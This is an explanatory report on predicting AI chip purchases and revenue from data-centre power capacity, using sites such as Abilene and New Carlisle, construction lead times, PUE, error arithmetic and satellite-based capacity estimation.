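# Forecasting AI chip demand from data-centre power capacity

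## What is a megawatt of data-centre capacity, and what has it to do with chip sales?

Data-centre power capacity is the amount of electricity that a building full of computers can use at any one moment. Owners and builders state it in megawatts (MW, a million watts) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). Some forecasters use it to predict sales of AI chips, the specialised processors, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, on which companies train and run AI models. They reason that an AI chip brings in no money until it is installed in a building with enough power and cooling, that such a building usually takes a year or more to construct, and that outsiders can see the construction. The amount of construction under way should therefore give some indication of how many chips companies will buy later.

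Builders measure data centres in watts rather than floor space because AI equipment uses so much electricity in so little space. A rack (cabinet) of 72 Nvidia GPUs uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size and growth of the AI industry from public evidence. One megawatt can therefore power fewer than ten of these racks.

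The largest AI data centre now operating is Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which the AI company Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists its capacity as about 1,037 MW, more than the average electricity use of the city of San Diego. Nvidia, the biggest seller of AI chips, took in $107.6 billion from its data-centre business in the three months to 25 October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. Amazon equips its sites with Trainium chips of its own design, so New Carlisle probably added little to Nvidia's revenue.

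### From empty land to running chips

The campus at Abilene, Texas, is easy to follow because its builder, its chip owner and outside observers have all published dates for it. The developer Crusoe builds it, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses them.

Land and power came first at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* reports that a 200 MW substation, which connects the site to high-voltage lines, went up in 2022, two years before ground clearing began for the data centre. A developer without power has little to rent out, and power is slow to get. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives 18 to 24 months for building a shell in most US markets, against an average national wait of four years for electricity.

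Developers then need building and water permits from local governments, and normally an air-quality permit too, because backup diesel generators pollute. They do not always apply before site work begins. Lockwood, who keeps notes on the Abilene site, records a January 2025 application for a 360.5 MW gas-fired plant there, more than half a year after the ground clearing.

The power agreement consists of several agreements. Dominion, Virginia's main electricity utility, starts with an "engineering letter of authorization", under which its engineers spend 9 to 12 months working out what equipment the site needs, what it will cost and when power could arrive. A construction letter follows, then an electric service agreement, which is the supply contract. A customer can withdraw after the engineering study and owe nothing further.

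Construction then begins. At Abilene, crews were clearing land for the first two of eight buildings by the end of May 2024. They put up the shell (walls and roof), then installed the transformers and the chillers, which are rows of outdoor machines that remove heat. The chips arrive late in construction. Oracle began delivering the first racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips in June 2025, when Building 1 had its chillers but interior work was due to continue until September. As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI allows 150 days between a finished roof and a working building, for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network.

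Energising a building means connecting it to a working power supply. Crusoe (2025) announced that it had energised the first two buildings within a year of starting work in June 2024. Epoch AI gives later dates for full operation, around 26 September 2025 for Building 1 and 24 December 2025 for Building 2. Both accounts can be right, because power can reach a building months before all its chips are running, and companies differ in what they mean by "operational". Epoch AI's timeline follows, with several dates estimated from satellite images.

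| Event at Abilene | Date | Months after first clearing | IT power in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground clearing, Buildings 1–2 | May 2024 | 0 | 0 |
| First Nvidia racks arrive | June 2025 | 12–13 | 0 |
| Building 1 operational | September 2025 | 16 | 103 MW |
| Building 2 operational | December 2025 | 19 | 206 MW |
| Buildings 3–4 operational | May 2026 | 24 | 412 MW |
| Buildings 5–6 operational | September 2026 | 27 | 618 MW |
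| Buildings 7–8 operational | November 2026 | 29 | 824 MW |

A campus this size opens in pieces over more than a year, so a single "completion date" for it does not mean much.

### IT power, facility power and PUE

IT power (in full, critical IT power) is the electrical power available to the computing equipment itself: the AI chips, the rest of the servers around them, the network and the storage. Facility power is what the whole site needs, including cooling, lighting and the electricity lost on the way to the machines. The ratio between them is power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

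PUE = facility power ÷ IT power

In Epoch AI's data, Abilene had 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power with two buildings running, a ratio of 1.4. At that ratio, the finished campus's 824 MW of IT power would require about 1,150 MW of facility power, close to the 1.2 GW total in DCD's *Crusoe begins construction on second phase of Abilene, Texas, data center campus*. Both 824 MW and 1.2 GW are fair descriptions of the campus, but a reader who took 1.2 GW for the power available to computers would overestimate how many chips the site could power by almost half.

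Engineers usually quote PUE as an average over a period, based on the energy a site has used. Google's data centres, for example, averaged 1.09 in 2025. Forecasters want the ratio at full capacity, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* calls peak PUE. It tends to be somewhat higher than the average because cooling uses the most power on hot summer days. When Epoch AI has no better evidence about a site, it assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else. A gigawatt of facility power leaves 833 MW for computing at 1.2 but only 714 MW at 1.4.

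### Built for, contracted, drawn

Even for one type of power, a site can have several capacity figures. New Carlisle runs at 1,037 MW of IT power now, and Amazon is expanding it to a projected 1,925 MW by 2028. A newspaper could report either figure as the size of the site.

Contracted capacity is an even looser measure. S&P Global (2025) reported that Dominion had about 47 GW of "contracted" data-centre capacity in late 2025, but that total included projects at every contract stage, starting with an engineering letter that does not oblige the customer to build anything. Only 9.8 GW, about a fifth, had reached an electric service agreement, according to Utility Dive.

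A data centre usually draws less electricity than its capacity allows. The 96 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks have 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power in total, but such sites use on average only 60 to 80% of their capacity, because machines sit idle or need maintenance. A power company needs to know the actual draw to plan its fuel, but the draw matters much less for chip sales, since the owner has paid for the chips whether or not they are busy.

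### Announced, under construction, energised

Capacity is announced when a company has said that it will build it. It may own the land by then, or have nothing but a press release. Connelly (2026), in *US data centre developers prioritise existing project pipelines*, gives the consultancy Wood Mackenzie's total for the United States in the first quarter of 2026: 331 GW disclosed, of which 43% was under active development. An opening date on an announcement is not much comfort either. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported a finding by the data firm Sightline Climate that up to 11 GW due to open in 2026 showed no sign of construction in February, although projects typically take 12 to 18 months to build. (SemiAnalysis, a research firm that keeps its own count of data centres, disputes Sightline's numbers.)

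Even for capacity already under construction, totals depend heavily on who is counting and where. *Data center demand exceeds expectations* (Steele, 2026) reports that the property firm JLL found 66 GW under construction in North America in mid-2026. CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026) gives 7.48 GW for the same half-year. Most of the gap is due to geography, since CBRE, a rival property firm, covers eight established markets, while JLL places 77% of the capacity under development in newer "frontier" markets such as West Texas and Ohio. Excluding those markets still leaves about 15 GW in JLL's total, twice CBRE's figure. Part of the remaining gap may be data centres that hyperscalers are building for themselves (JLL counts 28 GW of these), because CBRE's figures seem to cover mainly space for rent.

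Energised capacity is the smallest category and the hardest to dispute. In Texas in April 2026, companies had asked for 445.8 GW of large new connections through 2033, and 5.9 GW was energised, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. Another 3.2 GW had permission to switch on but had not yet done so. The Texas grid operator records an energised project at the highest consumption it has reached (ERCOT, 2026), so a half-filled building counts for less than the capacity its owner would claim.

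A headline about "gigawatts of data centres" could refer to any of these categories, and their totals can differ fiftyfold or more. The middle category looks the most useful for predicting chip purchases in the next couple of years, because much announced capacity will never be built and the chips for energised capacity have mostly been bought already.

### Wanting, ordering, shipping, paying, installing

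"Chip demand" can also mean several things. Strictly, it is the number of chips buyers want at the going price, which nobody observes directly. Orders are the commitments buyers have made to a seller. Shipments are the chips that leave the seller, often for a company that assembles them into servers. Revenue is what the seller books for them, usually around the time of shipment. Deployment comes last, when the chips are installed and working.

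Suppose a cloud company wants 100,000 chips. Its supplier is short of stock, so the company places a firm order for only 80,000, and 50,000 of those ship this quarter. The supplier's revenue this quarter reflects only the 50,000, and the company may not switch them on until next quarter. Epoch AI assumes a one-quarter lag between sale and deployment when it estimates which chips a data centre holds. Nvidia's $107.6 billion is revenue, so it measures what Nvidia delivered, which in a shortage can be well below what its customers wanted.

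Construction data also leaves out unmet demand. A company that wants two data centres but can get power for only one will start building only one. Forecasters can therefore use construction data to predict shipments, revenue and deployment, but they need a further inference to estimate demand in the strict sense.

### Why construction can lead

A leading indicator is a measurement that tends to move before the thing one wants to forecast. Housing permits, for example, are a leading indicator of boiler sales, because a builder needs a permit before digging the foundations and the house needs a boiler some months later. BOND, an investment firm, cites US Census Bureau data in which the average single-unit home takes 234 days from the start of work to completion. A boiler manufacturer who sees permits fall in the spring therefore has good reason to expect poor sales in the winter. The forecast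 is rough, because some permit holders build late or not at all, but builders can't easily install the boiler before they get the permit. The number of occupied houses would be less useful for this forecast, because those houses already have boilers.

Data centres follow the same sequence. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying GPUs takes about half a year, while building a data centre takes one to two years, or two to three for a very large one. A company that wants the chips and the building ready together can order the chips about six to eighteen months after construction starts. At Abilene, the first racks arrived about a year after the ground clearing. Buyers who fear a shortage may order chips earlier than they need to, which brings the order closer to the start of construction but doesn't bring delivery forward.

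Energised capacity comes too late to forecast chip purchases. At Abilene, Crusoe had power in the first two buildings at about the time Oracle's racks began to arrive, so Oracle must have ordered them earlier. Operational capacity comes later still. Both measures are useful for checking old forecasts, but they could lead chip purchases only if chips became scarcer than buildings, leaving finished buildings without chips.

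The lead varies. The AI company xAI got its first Colossus data centre running in 122 days by putting it in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee, so anyone watching for land being cleared would have had no warning.

Most large data centres start as empty fields, and this report tests whether a forecaster can estimate chip purchases one to two years ahead from the capacity visibly under construction today. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin shows how delays make this difficult. Work on its second phase paused in January 2025, and anyone who had already forecast chip purchases for it had to move them back by an unknown number of months. Epoch AI now projects that Fairwater will reach about 2,263 MW in 2028, which would make it the largest of the sites it tracks.

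## Why might capacity be easier to predict than chip revenue?

Several firms recommend starting with the buildings rather than predicting Nvidia's revenue directly from its guidance or its customers' spending plans. SemiAnalysis sells its *Datacenter Industry Model*, which forecasts capacity at more than 5,000 sites, to cloud companies, chip makers and investors. SynMax, which tracks construction by satellite, recommends in *The Megawatt Is the Bottleneck* watching for cleared land and the first structure on a site rather than for chips. ABI Research's *Active Data Center IT Capacity by Workload* (2026) forecasts capacity instead of server shipments or spending. All three firms sell capacity data, so they have an interest in recommending this approach.

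The argument that capacity is easier to predict rests on four claims. Data centres take a long and fairly regular time to build, so companies have already started building most of next year's capacity. The sites are few, large and impossible to move, and outsiders can see them. Owners fill powered space because it costs too much to leave empty. Revenue also depends on prices, product mix, launch dates, export rules and market share, which can't be seen in satellite images.

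### Construction takes a long time

Preparing to build a data centre in the United States takes longer than building it. According to BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026), hyperscalers need 5.3 years to develop one, including 3 years before construction starts, while other developers need 8.4 years, including 5.7 before construction. Construction itself therefore takes about 2.3 years for hyperscalers and 2.7 for other developers, a difference of only about five months. This is a good reason to count construction sites rather than announcements, because the slowest and most variable stage is over once construction starts.

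Other estimates of construction time mostly fall between one and three years. Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues (2025) examined US project records from 2003 to 2025 in *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*, a Federal Reserve Board working paper, and found that data centres worth more than $250 million took 20 months on average from groundbreaking to completion. Goldman Sachs analysts, cited by the American Public Power Association, estimate that a typical build takes 18 to 24 months once the developer has its permits.

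Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power. The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2, its second Memphis data centre, and proved optimistic. Epoch AI later reported 239 MW of IT power there in January 2026 and 946 MW in June, which suggests that reaching 1 GW of facility power took about 16 months.

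On an earnings call in August 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described land, power and shell as "often two to three years out", according to SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts on Nvidia’s quarter* (2026). His figure is longer than most estimates of construction alone, probably because he was including the time it takes to secure the land and the power.

Build times at individual sites vary more than "fairly regular" suggests. Among the large projects that Brandsaas and colleagues studied, a tenth finished within 10 months and another tenth took 35 months or longer. SynMax says its range of likely completion dates narrows by only 15% once the first structure appears. The total across many sites is more predictable, because early and late projects partly cancel out. SynMax also says it has never seen a developer cancel a project after clearing the land, but a cleared site can still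 stall, as Microsoft's Fairwater did when work on its second phase paused.

Faster building is a more serious problem for the method. In SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), the median build among 138 US projects due in 2025 is five months shorter than older planning assumptions suggest, which reduces the warning time by the same amount. In an extreme case, Meta cleared land at one site in late April 2025, had the first structures up eight weeks later, and installed its GPUs in large climate-controlled tents before the permanent building was ready. However, SynMax excludes the tents from its medians as outliers, and Meta's 11 projects taken together were slower than the industry average.

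Epoch AI has also had to move projected dates earlier. It once expected Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana to reach more than 1.5 GW in late 2029 or 2030. In September 2026, it projected that the campus would have 1,676 MW of IT power by January 2028.

### How far ahead construction can show

The method has a horizon of roughly one construction period. If large sites take about 20 months to build, companies are already building most of what will open in the next 20 months, and the forecaster mainly has to add it up and allow for delays. Beyond that, a growing share of capacity will come from sites where work hasn't started, so the forecast depends on announcements. The method gives a little less warning of chip deliveries, because racks arrive before a building opens (three or four months before, at Abilene's Building 1).

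Counts of sites under construction can predict capacity less far ahead when building speeds up. Suppose a forecaster counts those sites in January 2027 to predict capacity at the end of 2028, assuming that a build takes 24 months. If it takes only 18, companies can start sites as late as June 2027 and still open them in time, so the count misses half a year of starts. SynMax's *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16* treats the 35 GW of US projects that have cleared land since April 2025 as a ceiling on everything that can open from 2025 through 2027, but a few more builds like Meta's would push the total past it.

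In simulations by Brandsaas and colleagues, the range of possible US data-centre investment widened quickly as the forecasts looked further ahead. They simulated investment in buildings and equipment from the project plans on record in September 2025, varying only the rate at which companies would make new plans. They set that rate at a quarter of the recent pace, the same pace, or twice the pace. Across the three scenarios, annual investment ranged from $413 billion to $526 billion for the last quarter of 2026, about 15 months ahead, and from $357 billion to $921 billion for the last quarter of 2027.

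By one estimate, spending can be forecast about a year ahead, because a plan takes 11 months on average to reach groundbreaking, when spending starts. Finished capacity can be forecast further ahead because construction takes additional time. Counting plans as well as construction sites extends the horizon further still, but developers have historically abandoned about a third of their plans.

Forecasts for 2030 lie well outside any of these periods, and they have changed a lot. Between December 2025 and July 2026 BloombergNEF raised its forecast of US capacity in 2030 by 52%, to 118 GW, mainly because companies announced another 101 GW of projects. Companies that have never built a data centre are developing 52 of the 100 largest US projects, and in late 2025 the median project in that group was 8.7 times the size of anything its developer had finished.

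Forecasts for the near future have been steadier. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) reports that, over the preceding six months, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast for the end of 2026 by about 1% for sites that North American hyperscalers build for themselves, and by less than 5% for colocation, which is space that one company builds and others rent. A steady forecast can still be wrong, but we would expect this pattern if construction sites let forecasters predict capacity accurately in the near future but not much further ahead.

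Some forecasters claim to see much further ahead. McKinsey's *Powering AI* describes demand for data-centre power as "relatively certain" through 2030, based on announced projects, secured places in grid-connection queues and published capital plans. That is hard to reconcile with a respected forecaster changing its 2030 figure by half in seven months.

### Large sites are hard to hide

A company can keep its chip orders secret more easily than it can hide the chillers needed to cool a gigawatt of computers. Epoch AI measures this cooling equipment in satellite images and checks the result against permits and company statements. It expects that, 80% of the time, its estimate of a site's IT power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value and its estimate of the opening date will be within six months.

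These margins are wide for one building but still allow some useful predictions. In June 2026 Epoch AI concluded that no data centre would have much more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, because a larger site would have to be well under way already and it had looked at every known candidate.

Data centres are easier to track because they are concentrated in a few large sites, but this also means that cancelling one gigawatt campus can throw off a forecast, while cancelling one house would barely affect a housing forecast. In simulations by Brandsaas and colleagues, the outcomes for mid-2026 clustered around two values, depending on whether a handful of very large projects such as Stargate went ahead. Annual investment was about $240 billion at the 5th percentile and $450 billion at the 95th.

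Observers who look at the same visible sites also do not always agree. SynMax reports that SemiAnalysis expected 21 GW of data centres to come online in 2026, while SynMax expected 14 to 16 GW in the United States. SynMax objected that about 2 GW of the larger total was at sites where land had not been cleared, and that several more gigawatts would have to be finished before their median completion dates. SynMax says it has held its estimate since January, yet its April report put the likely total at around 10 GW, possibly because the two figures cover different sets of projects.

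Public trackers also miss much of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's tracker covered an estimated 44% of it by September 2026, up from an estimated 26% at the end of March, according to its *AI data centers*. The tracker concentrates on the largest sites and on the United States. Of the $89 billion in quarterly data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported in August 2026, about $40 billion came from customers other than the hyperscalers, including governments, ordinary companies and cloud firms in countries from Armenia to Malaysia. Forecasting Nvidia's total revenue requires estimating those sales as well.

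Satellite images also show buildings better than they show what the owner will put in them. Meta's Prometheus site began in 2017 as a conventional data centre, and Meta turned it over to AI work in early 2025, according to GlobeSt. An observer in 2024 would have had no reason to expect AI chips there. Epoch AI projected that the site's power would grow from 319 MW to more than 1,360 MW by late 2026.

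### The cost of an empty building

Capacity predicts chip purchases only if owners fill their buildings, and they have a strong incentive to do so. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a gigawatt of IT power costs about $44 billion to build and equip, of which $30 billion is for computing hardware and $14 billion is for the building, land, labour, power and cooling equipment. An owner who leaves a finished building empty earns nothing on that $14 billion.

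Most owners have users lined up well before that point. Data Center Frontier's *Reports* cites JLL's finding that customers had already committed to 95% of the capacity under construction in North America. Huang argues that these customers will want to fill it, because AI companies are short of computing power and could earn more with more of it.

The same costs are also a reason the building might not be filled with chips. To use the $14 billion building, the owner or tenant has to spend another $30 billion on hardware. If expected earnings from AI fell sharply, a sensible owner would ignore the money already spent and might well decide that the hardware wouldn't earn back its $30 billion cost. A signed lease doesn't guarantee chip purchases either, because the tenant has promised to pay rent but may not have ordered any chips.

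ABI Research expects some of this slack to appear even without a slump. It forecasts a growing gap between available and actively used capacity at the biggest cloud companies, because filling that gap will require new uses for AI.

A data centre can also look finished in satellite images before it is filled with working systems. In September 2025, Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues (2025) described three such Amazon campuses for Anthropic in *Amazon's AI Resurgence*, with more than 1.3 GW of IT capacity in total. They estimated that the campuses were not yet earning significant revenue, partly because Amazon was having trouble assembling systems with its new Trainium2 chip. They expected the problem to clear within months, so it affected the timing of the deployment much more than its size.

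### What else moves revenue

For a company that sells chips, the link between construction and income is a multiplication:

Revenue = new megawatts × revenue per megawatt × vendor's share

"New megawatts" means the IT power that customers equip during the period. "Revenue per megawatt" is all sellers' combined revenue from equipping one of those megawatts, and the vendor's share is the fraction of that revenue that goes to the company in question. A construction count gives an estimate of the new megawatts but very little information about the other two numbers.

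Revenue per megawatt can change quickly. Nvidia says the revenue it can earn per gigawatt more than doubled in two chip generations, from Hopper to Vera Rubin. A forecaster therefore has to know which generation will go into each building, and that depends on whether the new chips launch on time. Prices can also change within a generation. Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that memory had become more expensive than it expected, and SiliconANGLE reports that the company is passing the cost on to buyers.

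The product mix also makes revenue harder to predict. Epoch AI puts computing products at 80 to 85% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in recent years, with networking equipment making up the rest. The computing share also includes some rented cloud services and software, which Nvidia can sell without a new data centre opening.

Data-centre capacity can grow without raising an individual seller's chip revenue if the sites use another company's chips, as Amazon's Trainium sites do instead of Nvidia's. Export rules can have a similar effect, since a government can forbid a seller to supply a country that has plenty of data-centre space with power.

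The formula also leaves out chips that replace older ones, since these need no new megawatts. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said one campus reserved for OpenAI could support several rounds of upgrades over 20 years. BloombergNEF mentions faster replacement as one way chip sales could exceed what new construction can hold.

Revenue seems much harder to forecast than capacity, but a seller can sometimes predict it quite well. In August 2026 Nvidia forecast revenue growth of about 70% for its fiscal year 2028, which ends in January 2028. Based on its customers' plans, revenue would have doubled. Nvidia could commit to the lower figure without needing to know how many data centres were being built, because it knew roughly how many chips its suppliers would let it deliver. An outside forecaster who adopted the company's guidance would have had a reasonable estimate more than a year ahead.

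Poleg's *Three Layers of the AI Buildout* compares Nvidia's revenue since the end of 2022 with the capital spending of five big cloud companies and with US spending on data-centre construction. Nvidia's revenue rose first and fastest. One likely reason is that early buyers put GPUs into buildings they already had. Early in the boom, then, chip sales would have been a better guide to construction than the reverse. Bisnow's *Nvidia Earnings Show Strong But Shifting Data Center Demand* likewise treats Nvidia's results as a leading indicator for data centres.

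Spending forecasts have been less steady than SemiAnalysis's capacity forecast. According to BloombergNEF's *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, analysts raised their estimates of 14 large developers' 2027 spending by 56% between August 2025 and February 2026. The comparison favours capacity, however, because SemiAnalysis was forecasting a much nearer date.

### How the errors combine

Suppose customers equip 10,000 megawatts of new capacity with AI chips next year, chip sellers earn $30 million per megawatt, and one vendor has a 70% share of that revenue. The vendor's revenue would be $210 billion. Suppose also that the forecaster's typical error is 15% for the megawatts, 30% for revenue per megawatt and 10% for the share (so 70% might turn out to be 63% or 77%). All of these numbers are illustrative.

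If the three errors are independent, they partly cancel, because the forecaster will sometimes be too high on one number and too low on another. The usual approximation is to square the errors, add them and take the square root:

√(0.15² + 0.30² + 0.10²) = √0.1225 = 0.35

The typical error in revenue is therefore about 35%, or $74 billion. If the forecaster knew the megawatts perfectly, the first term would be zero and the error would fall by only about a tenth, to √0.10, or about 32% ($66 billion).

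Squaring is what makes the largest error dominate. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Error in new megawatts | Error in revenue per megawatt | Error in vendor's share | Error in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 10% | 59% |
| 15% | 30% | 10% | 35% |
| 0% | 30% | 10% | 32% |
| 15% | 15% | 10% | 23% |

A forecast of chip revenue can't be much more predictable than its least predictable part. Counting construction sites helps a great deal when the estimate of future capacity has an error of 50%. Once the estimate is within 15%, working on revenue per megawatt is more useful than buying more satellite images, because halving the error in revenue per megawatt improves the forecast far more than eliminating the error in capacity.

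Real errors are unlikely to be independent. At Denton, Texas, where the developer Core Scientific was preparing a site for the cloud company CoreWeave, Knuhtsen and colleagues list the redesign of Nvidia's GB200 system among the reasons for delay, because the building had to change too. A late chip can therefore delay both the megawatts and the revenue per megawatt, and a forecaster who expected both on schedule would overestimate both. If all three errors always went in the same direction, they would add up to about 55%.

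## How is future capacity estimated from construction sites?

A data-centre tracker lists sites with estimates of how much power each one has now, how much it will have later, and when. Forecasters estimate next year's capacity by reducing the figures for sites that look unlikely to open on time, then adding up the list. Most trackers are commercial products, and their makers keep part of the method private. Epoch AI publishes its method and data, including the spreadsheet of calculations behind each site, so its estimates are the easiest to trace from the first news story to a figure in megawatts.

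### Finding the sites

Epoch AI usually learns of a site through a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or another firm's database. For example, it learned of Amazon's data centres in Mississippi from the New York Times. It finds some sites by accident. While looking for one part of Meta's Prometheus site in an Ohio business park, its researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft data centres in the same park.

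A news story about a data centre may give only its county. The researchers then search the area in Google Earth and in free images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite. In Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large patch of freshly cleared land with buildings that matched an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana. If they find nothing in the images, they use AI tools to look for a document with the address, such as a permit.

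A planned data centre gets into the database only if construction has started and Epoch AI sees a significant chance that the owner will finish it. This rule keeps out most speculative announcements, but also means the database rarely extends more than two or three years ahead.

The database began in November 2025 with 13 American sites and now covers 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power. Epoch AI compared the computing capacity at these sites with its own estimate of all AI chips sold, and puts the database's coverage at 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Scaling 15.7 GW up to the whole world gives 34 GW at 46% coverage, 52 GW at 30% and 20 GW at 79%. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because the database leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024, and older chips do less computing per megawatt.

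The database's total is also a poor measure of construction because its coverage is growing. Coverage was about 26% at the end of March, so part of the rise since then comes from adding sites that already existed. To measure growth, a forecaster has to compare the same sites on two dates. Individual entries change quickly enough to make this worthwhile. Epoch AI now lists xAI's Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW of IT power, up from 946 MW in June, which makes it the largest operating site, ahead of Amazon's New Carlisle.

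### Reading a site from above

From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI looks for three features in combination:

- cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, which appears as rows of boxes with fans on top;
- backup generators, usually diesel, which appear as a row of plain rectangles along one side;
- a substation, which in the United States looks like a grey slab covered with boxes and cables.

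A large building with only trucks and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

These features need different kinds of image. Sentinel-2 passes over roughly every three days, and its images show land clearing and new roofs in clear weather. Counting the fans on a chiller takes images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less, which companies such as Airbus and Vantor sell. The Federation of American Scientists gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so trackers get these images less often. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026) had only two high-resolution images of that Texas site, the later one from March. The site had no power online, so the projection of 857 MW must have come largely from filings and company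 statements.

Analysts also look for less obvious signs that a building is operating. In its March 2026 notes on Abilene, Epoch AI recorded that Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete but had fewer cars parked beside them than Buildings 1 and 2, so they might still be starting up. It later dated both buildings to May. For some sites it uses drone footage, including thermal images that can show whether a building is giving off heat.

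Some data centres have few external features from which to estimate capacity. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, and Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover it, although one of these data centres can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, and some substations in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates are too.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is hard to tell from them how many chips a site has, what type they are or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that no image shows the chips, but defends using images to follow construction and make broad estimates of capacity. Its study, whose author had worked on Epoch AI's tracker, found inconsistencies between images and company announcements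 for a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and for xAI's first Colossus site. That seems a good reason to use images even if they give only a rough idea of the power inside.

### Permits and company statements

Permits give a better idea of what a company plans to build than images, which show what it has already built. The most useful is the air-quality permit, which gives the number of backup generators and the capacity of each. Owners often install enough backup to run the whole site at its peak, so a hypothetical permit for 60 generators of 3 MW each would suggest a facility power of about 180 MW.

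This shortcut works less well for the biggest AI data centres, whose backup generators increasingly cover far less than their peak power. Epoch AI therefore checks the generator total against other evidence. Permit applications for gas turbines are often more informative, since they may include blueprints, the number of buildings planned and the owner's name.

Companies also disclose some figures. Crusoe's 2024 impact report gave Abilene's power capacity and number of GPUs, and Elon Musk has posted details of the two Colossus sites. Such statements can be the best evidence available, but they describe plans at least as often as what has been built.

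SemiAnalysis uses a longer list of documents, with different evidence for each stage of a project. It starts with property records and zoning changes, then uses software to look for grading, foundations and steel in frequent satellite images. Once the shell is up, it estimates the design capacity from the roofline, the generator yard and the cooling plant, and confirms power from utility filings and public-records requests.

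Documents can reveal problems that pictures of a site would not show. At a New Mexico campus for Oracle, the on-site power plant needs gas from an unbuilt pipeline. Knuhtsen and colleagues followed the pipeline's federal filings, and in May 2026, after regulators opened a full review of the route, they moved their estimate of when the campus would first have power from 2027 to 2029.

### From fans to megawatts

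Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so an owner has to install enough cooling to match the computers. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's cooling capacity from visible features, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of the unit. It then uses two formulas:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

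Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from equipment other than computers, such as power supplies and lighting. Cooling capacity is therefore between IT power and facility power, and the overhead is between 1 and the peak PUE.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how this works. A satellite image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these the model predicts 210.5 MW of cooling, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit for the same building gives the towers' nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons per minute equal one "cooling tower ton", which removes 4,396 watts of heat:

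144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%. To estimate IT power, the forecaster still has to divide the cooling capacity by the overhead. Google's default peak PUE in the model is 1.2, so the overhead must lie between 1 and 1.2, which puts the building's IT power between about 175 and 210 MW. With an overhead of 1.1, chosen here for illustration, IT power would be 191 MW and facility power 230 MW.

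The permit confirms how much heat the towers can remove, but the computers may produce less than that. If Google installed one of the seven towers as a spare, the estimate of the building's capacity would be 17% too high.

The analyst also has to recognise the type of cooling, because an evaporative cooling tower removes much more heat than a dry, air-cooled unit of similar size. Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. A similar mistake that gave a plausible figure would be much harder to notice.

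### How large the errors are

According to the product specifications, a cooling unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the owner runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. In other cases, it compared the model's figures with a different kind of estimate, such as one based on the number of chips, and they were between 77% and 118% of that estimate.

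These results probably make the model look slightly more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI tuned it using the same reference data. The margin of error given earlier, a factor of 1.4, is more cautious. For an estimate of 200 MW, it gives a range of 143 to 280 MW, with a one-in-five chance that the true value lies outside it.

The estimated total for many sites should be more accurate than the estimate for any one of them. An 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 corresponds to a typical error of about 26%. If 25 sites of equal size had independent errors of that size, the typical error in their total would be about 5%. But a mistake in the model itself, such as an overhead that is too low, would push every estimate in the same direction, so the errors would not cancel.

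The best protection against error is to estimate the same site in several ways. Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power per building at Abilene, some reported directly and others derived from its models of cooling and chips. (Multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip is more reliable than counting fans, but companies seldom reveal how many chips a site has.) The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent. That gives 1,176 MW for all eight buildings, close to the 1.2 GW that DCD reported for the campus. The highest estimate would have given 1,520 MW.

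### Estimating the opening date

To estimate when a building will open, Epoch AI adds 150 days to the date the roof is finished. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, it pushes back its estimate until there is evidence of both.

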